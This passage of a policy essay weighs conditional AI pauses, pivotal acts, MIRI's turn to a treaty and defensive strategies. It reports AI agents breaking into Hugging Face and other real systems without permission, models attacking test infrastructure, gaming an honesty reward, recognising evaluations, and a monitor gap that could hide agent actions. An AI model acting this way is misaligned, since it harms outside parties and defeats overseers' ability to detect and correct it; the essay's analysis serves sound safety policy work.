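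Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack on 11 July. OpenAI then acted quickly, stopping the ExploitGym runs the same day and all training of the research model responsible on 25 July. It announced a broader training pause on 18 August, 38 days after the attack began and 29 days after attribution, but these figures overstate the delay because the halt had already happened. The delay is longer if measured from when OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the attack.

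OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. Outsiders have little independent evidence on this point. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings all came before that period, and the response came after it.

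The test and the decision were the slow steps. OpenAI could halt a run within hours once somebody decided to, but on 27 June the people who saw the alarm were allowed to let the run continue, and did. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless staff can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The September incident gave an early indication of how such a rule works in practice. On 20 September an agent assigned to identify the author of a blog post found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a misconfigured internet address service. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person soon began to review it. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento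 de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). That is far better than letting a run continue for weeks, but it is about five times as long as the August rule allows, if this alarm was serious enough for the rule to apply.

### Whether a test can give the warning first

The companies mostly stopped after an accident. A conditional pause is supposed to come earlier, when a test reveals the danger before anyone is harmed. But in 2026, the tests were becoming inadequate for the strongest models.

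METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A developer that promised to stop at 40 hours could not tell from this test whether its model had reached that threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same problem, because a model that barely masters the test would get the same score as one far beyond it.

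Developers can partly solve this by acting as soon as they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did so on 7 August, when it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because the model might be Critical. This approach causes more false alarms. A developer that has to stop whenever its tests are no longer difficult enough will stop often and be tempted to write a looser rule.

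Tests of how a model behaves are even less reliable. In its later assessment of Claude's break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help to catch the same failure again, but the company says it is still hard to find a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

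A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a trap to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs that simulated the original test. GPT-6 Astra never did, but a model that had spotted the trap would also score zero. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The amended card also discusses cases in which a model reasons in its written working about how it will be graded.

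Anthropic's incidents may have involved the opposite mistake. The company had told Claude that its environment was simulated and had no internet access. Anthropic thinks that when Claude saw evidence that it was attacking real systems, it may have interpreted the evidence so that it could keep believing the environment was simulated. If so, Claude's belief that it was in a test contributed to real harm.

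Monitoring during training offers a more encouraging example. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded only three days of training and changed the environments that had taught the model to do this. Nobody outside the company was harmed.

Persistent cheating in training might serve as a trigger that developers can observe early. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating had been rewarded or could be. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic ran the simulations on its own models and does not claim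 that cheating is the only cause of such behaviour.

Even a good monitor helps only if people act on its warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June. The monitors themselves may also have gaps. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

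### Why accept a conditional pause at all

The strongest reason to wait for a trigger is that an immediate moratorium delays useful AI even if the danger never appears, while a conditional pause requires little more than testing until something triggers it. Once triggered, a halt is a heavy burden. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei thought it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

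Conditional pauses can also attract people who disagree about the danger. Suppose a halt would cost each of two developers $10 billion. One thinks its models have a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the other thinks its models have a 50% chance. An immediate halt would cost each of them the full amount, but a conditional halt has an expected cost of $100 million for the first and $5 billion for the second. The sceptic can sign at little expected cost, and the worried developer gets a halt in the cases it fears, provided that the test works.

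But a company that agrees to a pause because the cost seems remote may not keep to it once the cost is real. The sceptic's bill rises from $100 million to $10 billion on the day the trigger is met, which gives the company a strong reason to dispute the test, declare its safeguards adequate or rewrite the policy. Anthropic's change of February 2026 shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise even before anyone asks it to keep it.

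Amodei (2026) takes a more loosely conditional position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The trigger is therefore the company's own belief, with no stated test for it.

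Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a company could pause exactly when its trigger requires and still run out of time, because it would have only a few months to do years of work. If safety work moves faster than he expects, or if a halt can be repeated at each new level of capability, the shorter pauses of 2026 look more useful.

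Some of these weaknesses come from leaving the decision to the company that would lose money by pausing. Amodei has asked for legislation that would take part of that decision away from companies. According to WPXI, he wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, and to have government agencies or testers they license examine commercial models. Such a law would still impose only a conditional pause and depend on tests that can measure the strongest models, but a company that wanted to continue would have to persuade someone outside it that its safeguards were good enough.

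## The argument for a pivotal act

A pause binds only developers who agree to it or whom a government can compel. Supporters of a pivotal act believe that sooner or later some developer will refuse to pause, no government will be able to force it to, and that one developer will be enough to cause a catastrophe. They conclude that the first careful group to build a sufficiently powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else.

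### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term originally covered disasters too, so an AI that wiped out humanity would also have been pivotal. In November 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) edited the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to limit the term to good events that settle the outcome or greatly raise the chance of a good one.

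Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term because he expects people to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who would rather study unemployment among truck drivers, an easier subject, could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility makes an arms race harder to prevent. Each step could be true, but the research would still be one small influence among thousands.

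Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace is a good superintelligence, and a black ace is a fatal one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would hardly matter.

By this standard, curing cancer is not pivotal. It might be pivotal to make some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today, and this need not involve advanced AI. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

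Bensinger has since defended the narrow sense of "pivotal act". In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he said a delay counts as pivotal only if it leads to lasting safety.

### The premises and the missing assumption

The argument runs as follows:

1. Aligning a powerful AI is hard, and one failure could kill everyone.
2. Soon after one group can build such an AI, several others will be able to.
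3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop all of them.
4. Therefore the first careful group to build one must use it to stop the rest.

The conclusion also holds only if the careful group can align its own AI well enough to use it. This condition is in tension with the claim that alignment is hard, because greater difficulty increases the need for somebody to stop careless developers but makes it less likely that anybody has an AI they can trust to do so.

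Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* to explain why he expected developers to fail. The essay describes a pivotal act as something a survivable future would require but that nobody knew how to do safely. He had little hope that a laboratory could carry one out, though some people read the essay as a plan for doing so.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no safe act is strong enough

The difficulty would disappear if the act could be performed by what Yudkowsky calls a "passively safe" AI, one too weak to do serious damage whatever it tries to do. He argues that no such AI could perform it. Being safe is not enough, because the AI must also stop a rival laboratory from building something lethal six months later.

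He argues that if people could stop all dangerous AI projects without advanced AI, they could start today. He thinks they can't, because other actors of similar strength oppose them. The AI must therefore find a plan that people could not have found themselves, so its operators will not understand the plan well enough to check all its consequences before carrying it out.

They also cannot train the AI by letting it practise the act. Practice would involve many failed attempts, and other people would notice repeated attempts to destroy the world's AI chips. The AI would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones it had never encountered. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively keeps it from melting down.

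Yudkowsky chose "burn all GPUs" as his example because he could honestly disown it, whereas he believed every real candidate for a pivotal act was too extreme for polite political discussion. He calls it a mild overestimate of what a pivotal act requires, and says that anyone with a powerful AI should choose an act for which the AI would be easier to align. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking whether a method could control a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He says many proposals fail because they produce a system too weak to do this or would not keep a stronger one under control.

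In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects two steps in this reasoning. He thinks people could check an AI's proposals, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research. He also expects the first very powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people, without needing to practise the whole project.

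His point about checking is stronger for research than for a pivotal act. Scientists can test a proposed alignment method on small systems and reject it if it fails. A worldwide intervention happens only once, and its designer might be an AI trying to deceive the people checking it, a situation ordinary engineers have little experience with.

According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, the GPU example assumes an AI that is "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The reviewer has more hope for AI that learns human values, and prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the defence takes. But the reviewer's system would still need a sufficiently strong aligned AI, so the new name does not make the technical task much easier.

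### How hard alignment is, and how soon others follow

Christiano agrees that alignment must work the first time failure would be fatal. But he thinks people can learn a good deal before then, since researchers can already study small-scale failures and try out remedies. Yudkowsky points out that MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would allow itself to be shut down. Christiano considers this weak evidence that alignment is hard, because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. In his view, society has put so little effort into alignment that nobody yet knows how hard it is.

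The incidents of 2026 give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. After break-ins by their models, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they train and monitor those models, which is the kind of learning Christiano expected. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave. Yudkowsky had warned that more capable systems would show problems that earlier systems never had.

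In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that other groups will follow the first within six months to three years. The lower figure looks realistic for the leading American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. But such a short lead also makes a pivotal act harder. The leader would have a few months to align its system, choose an act and carry it out, and would need to be strong enough that nobody could resist.

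The argument assumes that a single company could gain a decisive lead, which is plausible only if AI goes from manageable to overwhelming very quickly. Christiano expects AI to get better at research gradually, including research on AI itself. Before any system could easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones would already have transformed science and industry, and many people would have access to them. A single company might therefore never have a decisive lead.

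People still disagree about how firmly Yudkowsky's side predicted a sudden jump. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one reader recalls talk of an AI that would improve itself within days or months before anything else came close. Another cites a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky took no position on speed but stressed the need to cope with the fastest plausible case. If a jump is merely possible, it makes more sense to prepare for one than to rest humanity's survival on a careful group being the one that makes it.

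### Whether politics could stop the others

Of the three premises, supporters of a moratorium most need to reject the claim that persuasion and regulation will fail. Yudkowsky's standard for success is hard to meet, because even a rule that stops every large company fails if an open-source group builds a lethal system a year later.

Christiano agrees with much of this. He says that refraining from building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem and requires a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

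Christiano nevertheless thinks it takes extreme confidence about politics to prefer a pivotal act. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require a company to gain overwhelming force and then use it only for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same force would let the company dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how effectively they would respond.

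Restricting powerful computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but Christiano thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. Suppose, for illustration, that politics has a 5% chance of producing the restriction, while a company has a 1% chance of aligning a powerful enough AI in time. Pessimism about governments is therefore not enough to justify the pivotal act, and its supporters must also show that the technical route is more likely to work.

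### What the intention does to a company

Andrew Critch criticized the argument in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project would probably follow the first safe one if the world allowed it. But he disagreed that the first group must therefore shut down the others by force.

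Critch argued that it is a mistake to assume that the developer has to act alone. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other AI capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted that they were possible or dangerous, and those outsiders can help to bring in regulation. This answers the premise about politics only if the demonstrations persuade enough governments in time, and neither Critch's argument nor the original one establishes whether they would.

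His other objections concern what happens to a company that merely plans a pivotal act. A company preparing to shut down its rivals through sabotage, mass persuasion or threats must hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will be reluctant to cooperate with it. As it grows, its employees will trust one another less, because a newcomer who questions the plan may seem likely to betray it. If the company gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves.

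Employees also change jobs and talk, so rivals will learn of the plan. Those rivals may fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder to get a powerful AI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should worry, because employees who would attack other companies for the greater good might decide that the greater good requires stealing the AI from their employer.

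Critch offers these as predictions and gives no example of a company that suffered this way. By his account, the most successful laboratories of the time did not hold this philosophy, so there was little experience to draw on. The predictions are still plausible, particularly about racing, because a company cannot easily keep years of preparation secret. But if Christiano is right about how governments would react to overwhelming force, a company that disowned any such plan would still frighten them once it had that force.

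Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build and use those tools themselves, partly because an AI that designed or carried out the intervention might be deceiving them. He would divide the work among many institutions.

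One reader of Critch's April post described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need nobody's agreement, and someone with unlimited political power would need no advanced AI. Realistic plans need some of each, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. Critch welcomed the idea. On that view, a moratorium would rely mostly on political ability and a pivotal act mostly on technical ability.

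### Lowering the danger without stopping everyone

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided because aligned AI can reduce the danger in less drastic ways, none of which has to be enough on its own. It can speed up alignment research, provide convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI might do, and use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

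Suppose the world faces a 10% risk of catastrophe every year for ten years. Its chance of surviving the decade is about 35%. If aligned AI halves the annual risk and shortens the dangerous period to five years, the chance of survival rises to about 77%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how several partial improvements could do as much as a pivotal act.

The calculation assumes that the danger is spread over time and that any reduction in it helps. Yudkowsky expects something closer to a deadline, after which some careless group will certainly build a lethal system unless somebody stops it. He also doubts that evidence of danger would be enough to prevent this. He argues that if a careful laboratory discovered that its model was planning to kill people and refused to run it, a less careful one could still destroy the world two years later. Better alignment research would not help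 either if the careless group ignored it.

Christiano says that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he gives none for this one. It depends largely on his expectation that AI will greatly accelerate alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If AI becomes that dangerous first, the faster research will come too late.

### Bensinger's defence

Bensinger replied to Critch that people were using "safer" in two ways. A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world may be more likely to suffer one. He compared this to the early months of COVID-19, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests. The agency prevented any harm that faulty tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

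He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and thought that any unnecessary step added while a careful group was building and aligning its AGI could be suicidal. But he was "a big fan" of non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field at once. A person could therefore want a pause now and also believe that someone would need to perform a pivotal act later.

Bensinger objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, not to plans that many institutions share. He argued that if a pivotal act proves necessary, a group that has thought about it for decades will choose better than one that starts in the last few weeks. This is a good argument for open analysis, but it does not answer Critch's concern about companies that adopt such an act as their goal, since academics can study pivotal acts without any company planning one.

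His own example was less destructive than burning GPUs. An AGI would help build emulations of human brains, which are detailed computer simulations that think as the originals do. Thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Arbital describes a similar plan with fifty researchers running 10,000 times faster than normal, which would give each of them about 27 years to think in a single day. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, but without being in a race.

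The example shows that a pivotal act need not destroy property on a huge scale. This one would still give a great deal of power to whoever runs the emulations, and the local interventions would need some authority behind them.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, put the chance that the solution would be an act planned as a pivotal act at roughly 2% to 5%. He argued that the concept replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one, and makes people overlook the small changes that could together move the world onto a safer path. He also thought Bensinger had the stigma backwards, at least on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. He said people there tended to dismiss the gentler proposals as naive.

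Kulveit challenged readers of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Bensinger answered that AGI would be new, and that general lessons about complex systems wouldn't help if AGI proved to be an exception. He predicted that humanity would die unless somebody used new technology to stop AGI from spreading. The lack of precedents and the novelty of AGI are both weak evidence about how likely a pivotal act is to be needed.

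### Whether the act would buy enough time

Supporters of a pivotal act usually assume that once rival projects are gone, the winners can take as long as they need. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* disputes this. In its scenario, a limited AI removes all outside competition while a group of enhanced humans works on what comes next. It argues that internal pressure can still force the group to rush its choice of goals for a far more powerful successor.

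In another scenario from the comments, the AI has the UN Security Council's approval and permanently shuts down every competing project. Voters worldwide must then quickly choose the successor's goals. One option would combine everyone's preferences using a method with an unnoticed flaw. If voters choose it, people live long and pleasant lives, but humanity dies out over a few dozen generations. More time for analysis might have exposed the flaw.

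The scenario assumes that the choice is urgent, so it shows that the problem is possible but not that it is likely. It does identify a task that remains after competitors are shut down, which is deciding what a superintelligence should aim at. Winning the race does not guarantee that the winners will decide this patiently.

Readers of the post also disagreed about what counts as a pivotal act. Its original title was *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, and one reader objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic improvement in the odds. That definition is easier to use for rejecting exaggerated claims about small projects than for classifying a large act with uncertain consequences.

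### How MIRI came to seek a treaty

Yudkowsky's public emphasis changed within a year of *AGI Ruin*. In June 2022 he wrote that the world could not simply decide not to build AGI. In March 2023 he called in TIME for governments to impose a worldwide moratorium. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that most of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying out a pivotal act, and in the 2023 debate on pausing AI he defended a total stop.

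MIRI made the change official in January 2024. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the institute changed its strategy because it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. It continued to support some technical research, but its top priority was now public communication and policy change.

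One reader of the MIRI (2024) announcement summarized the logic as saying that if nobody can speed up alignment, somebody has to slow down capabilities. The reader also wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it was setting up several teams for the new strategy.

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She wrote that MIRI believed nothing less would prevent misaligned, smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity. MIRI published its draft treaty the following year.

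Both of the newsletter's reasons are about what is likely to work. Neither is an objection to one group stopping the rest by force, and the draft treaty still allows force but leaves the decision to states. Greater pessimism about alignment weakens the case for a pivotal act more than the case for a treaty, because the act requires an aligned AI at the start. A treaty can begin without one, provided governments maintain it long enough for somebody to find a way forward.

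MIRI's change also weakens the old premise that politics will fail, but only a little, because MIRI qualified its hope about governments in the newsletter with the words "relatively speaking". The draft treaty doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, since that claim was about acts that have to wait for AI. In 2022 he mentioned a worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software only to show how little the major developers could achieve by holding back. The treaty's limits on chips and research are meant to bring about such a halt.

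## Action spread over many institutions, and defensive measures

In June 2022 Critch suggested a pivotal process, in which many institutions would share the work. By 2024 MIRI had stopped hoping for a pivotal act and was asking governments for a treaty.

### Building the AI immune system

Critch's AI immune system would combine a much more secure internet with pulse emitters that shut down rogue AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that it is safer for states and companies to build this piecemeal, because the world would not change all at once and people could find a faulty part before they depended on it. He also thinks it is easier, because no participant seems about to impose something drastic on everyone else, and no laboratory has to recruit people willing to do so. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage it, and he leaves aside whether this system would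 be enough.

Yudkowsky's questions about monitoring and violence apply however people divide the work. When he asked whether Critch meant to use AI drones to kill political leaders who refused, he was exaggerating a real difficulty. If 190 countries install emitters and three refuse, a rogue AI can run in those three, so the willing countries must either accept that risk or force the others to comply. Critch's argument works much better for the secure internet, since a country that repairs its own software is safer whatever its neighbours do.

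Other readers asked how the emitters would know when to fire. A commenter who works on hardware and software systems sketched a design. Many computers would inspect internet traffic, but they could send only short alerts in a fixed format to a central machine with no other connection to the internet. Each computer would also send a signal 100 times a second so the central machine can detect if one crashes. A person would review every alert before any emitter fires.

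The commenter thought engineers could make such a system hard to hack, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes anything a computer could look for. False alarms would be serious because, the commenter believed, even a non-nuclear pulse needs a warhead, and the target might be in another country. If the system checked a billion computers a day and wrongly suspected one in a million, reviewers would have to dismiss 1,000 false alarms every day without making a mistake. A less sensitive detector would miss more rogue AIs. Another reader pointed out that constantly updating the detector to recognise new ones would give intruders more ways in.

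### Whether small changes can add up

As an example of the gradual improvements he thought people were overlooking, Kulveit described a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. That is an expected 16% a year. If it applies each year to the developers who remain unpersuaded, about 58% would be expected to take safety seriously after five years. This would be a great success if the danger grows with the number of careless developers, but the remaining 42% would still be a serious concern if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

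Bensinger objected that plans with many steps and actors have more points of failure and make flaws harder to spot. Kulveit thought this caricatured gradual approaches, and Bensinger answered that he was only describing a drawback to keep in mind.

The size of that disadvantage depends on whether every part must succeed. If a plan needs five institutions to succeed and each independently has an 80% chance, it works about 33% of the time. But if five defences each stop half of all attacks, and they fail independently, together they stop about 97%. The emitters are closer to the first case, because they are useless without accurate detectors and access to every country. Software repairs, vaccines and air filters are closer to the second.

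Bensinger's deeper reason for doubting gradual change was that he expected AGI to be a new invention, as different from earlier AI as a washing machine is from a chariot. He also compared a good outcome to a lock that only a very specific key will open. Because Bensinger and his colleagues expected sudden jumps on several questions at once, Kulveit suspected that they had a general taste for sudden changes and then found arguments to support it. Bensinger said that all these expectations followed from two claims, that AGI is an invention and that general intelligence is powerful. Neither Bensinger nor Kulveit had evidence that could settle the disagreement.

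Another reader wanted the two sides to argue about a specific plan, and complained that nobody had described a pivotal process as concretely as others had described destroying the hardware. That criticism was fair in 2022, but Scher and colleagues have since drafted a treaty with a detailed plan that divides the work among many governments. The plan also includes military strikes, so Yudkowsky's questions about violence apply to it too.

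### Three proposals for defence

People can start on defensive measures without everyone's agreement. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call the general aim "societal adaptation", meaning reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

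Three more specific proposals address different dangers. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), proposes using AI labour to keep later AI under control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for speeding up technologies that favour defenders. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that societies should prepare during the months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

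| | What people would build | Against which threat | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Provably secure software, monitoring for rogue AI, tools against manipulation, automated alignment research | AI that escapes human control | AI that sabotages the safety work; too little time or political will |
| Buterin | Secure computers, air filtering, open-source vaccines, tools for judging claims | Attackers of every kind, including AI and overbearing governments | AI that arrives before the defences; reckless armed forces |
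| Toner | Better-protected infrastructure, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment | People who use AI for hacking or biological weapons | AI takeover; several new threats within a few years |

### Using AI to protect against AI

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. Developers can use each generation of AI to build a more capable one, and this could soon happen faster than anyone can make the new systems safe. But people can also use each safe generation to do alignment research, judge risks and hold back development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace the first or restrain it.

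Some of the work would protect the world outside the laboratories. AI systems could prove mathematically that important software does only what its designers specified, which would leave a rogue AI fewer computers to break into. They could also watch for rogue activity and help develop rapid tests and vaccines. Even ordinary commercial AIs would help a little by competing for the money and influence that a rogue AI might otherwise gain. Carlsmith thinks many such improvements, made by many people, could achieve what others expect from a single act, and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

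The same labour could also produce weapons. Carlsmith's list of uses includes cyberattacks that shut down dangerous AI projects, and AI for armies that enforce limits on development. A programme that begins with software repairs could therefore later supply the means of coercion that Yudkowsky asked about.

The plan needs AI systems that are strong enough to help but, given the precautions around them, too weak to take control from humanity. Carlsmith is not sure that people will make much use of the period when such systems exist, or that it will last. In the summer of 2026, Astra discovered two unreported software flaws, which is the kind of work defenders need, but OpenAI's agents also used similar skills to break into Hugging Face.

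According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders think that AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, and that those people will probably need enhanced intelligence first. If they are right, AI can do little of the alignment work in time, and a long pause has to come first. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

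### Defensive acceleration

The "d" in Buterin's "d/acc" stands for several words, among them defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants people to accelerate technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying and that don't require trust in a central authority, because that authority may itself cause the disaster.

He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters clean the air in most buildings, and pocket devices warn people when the virus is present. About 60% of people put on masks when warned and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak dies away within two months. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5, the precautions need to cut transmission among the 60% by a little more than half to end the outbreak. The outbreak can end even if the other 40% ignore the advice, whereas three countries that ignored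 Critch's emitters could defeat that system.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence might be only about five years away, too soon to build all these defenses. He offers two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability for the people who use, supply or develop AI, and perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. Liability for owners would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, but it would also make some victims of an attack pay for the damage the attacker did with their equipment.

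If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. New industrial AI chips would run only if they received three digital signatures every week from international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would work for all of these chips or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own armed forces. A three-month training run would take two and a half years after a 90% cut and 25 years after a 99% cut.

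This conditional pause depends on a mechanism installed in chips beforehand, and it could not work until most industrial chips in use had it. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop them alone. A cut that deep would also remove most of the computing power that Carlsmith wants to use for safety. Buterin himself calls the idea a stopgap, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

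### How many months defenders get

Toner starts from the same fall in costs. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so a government that wanted to keep one dangerous ability from terrorists permanently would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* draws a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and which governments could enforce only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

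Toner therefore treats the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use this time to help hospitals and power companies improve their security, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting to release open versions of new models, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

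The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured one such buffer, the lag between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models cost much less to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

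Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported a similar estimate in June from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, who said the gap might be only five to seven months. On that estimate, open models would match the best closed systems of June 2026 between November 2026 and January 2027.

A hospital group might have 1,200 computer systems to repair. Its staff start work when a new closed model shows which kinds of attack are coming. They need two months to find and test the repairs and can then fix 200 systems a month, so the whole job takes eight months. The table shows how many systems are still exposed when an open model catches up with the closed one, and how many would be if the developer had given the staff access to the closed model three months before its release.

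| Gap between closed and open models | Exposed if work starts at release | Exposed with three months' early access |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 800 | 200 |
| 6 months | 400 | 0 |
| 7 months | 200 | 0 |
| 10 months | 0 | 0 |

The systems and repair rates in this example are invented, but the change in the gap was measured, and it would double the share of systems still exposed, from a third at the low end of the range for 2025 to two thirds at the low end of the newer range. A model that also doubled the speed of repairs would cut the work from eight months to five, which is still too long if the gap is four months.

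Early access gives defenders a head start on the public, but it may not give them more time before comparable open models arrive. AISI measured the open models' lag from the closed models' release. If open developers learn by studying released models, holding a model back delays them too. A delay like the one before Anthropic released Mythos, from February to June, would then give defenders who had the model throughout about eight months instead of four. If open developers progress on their own, their models would arrive on the same date with or without the delay, so early access would give defenders no more time than an immediate release. It would still keep the closed model away from attackers until its release.

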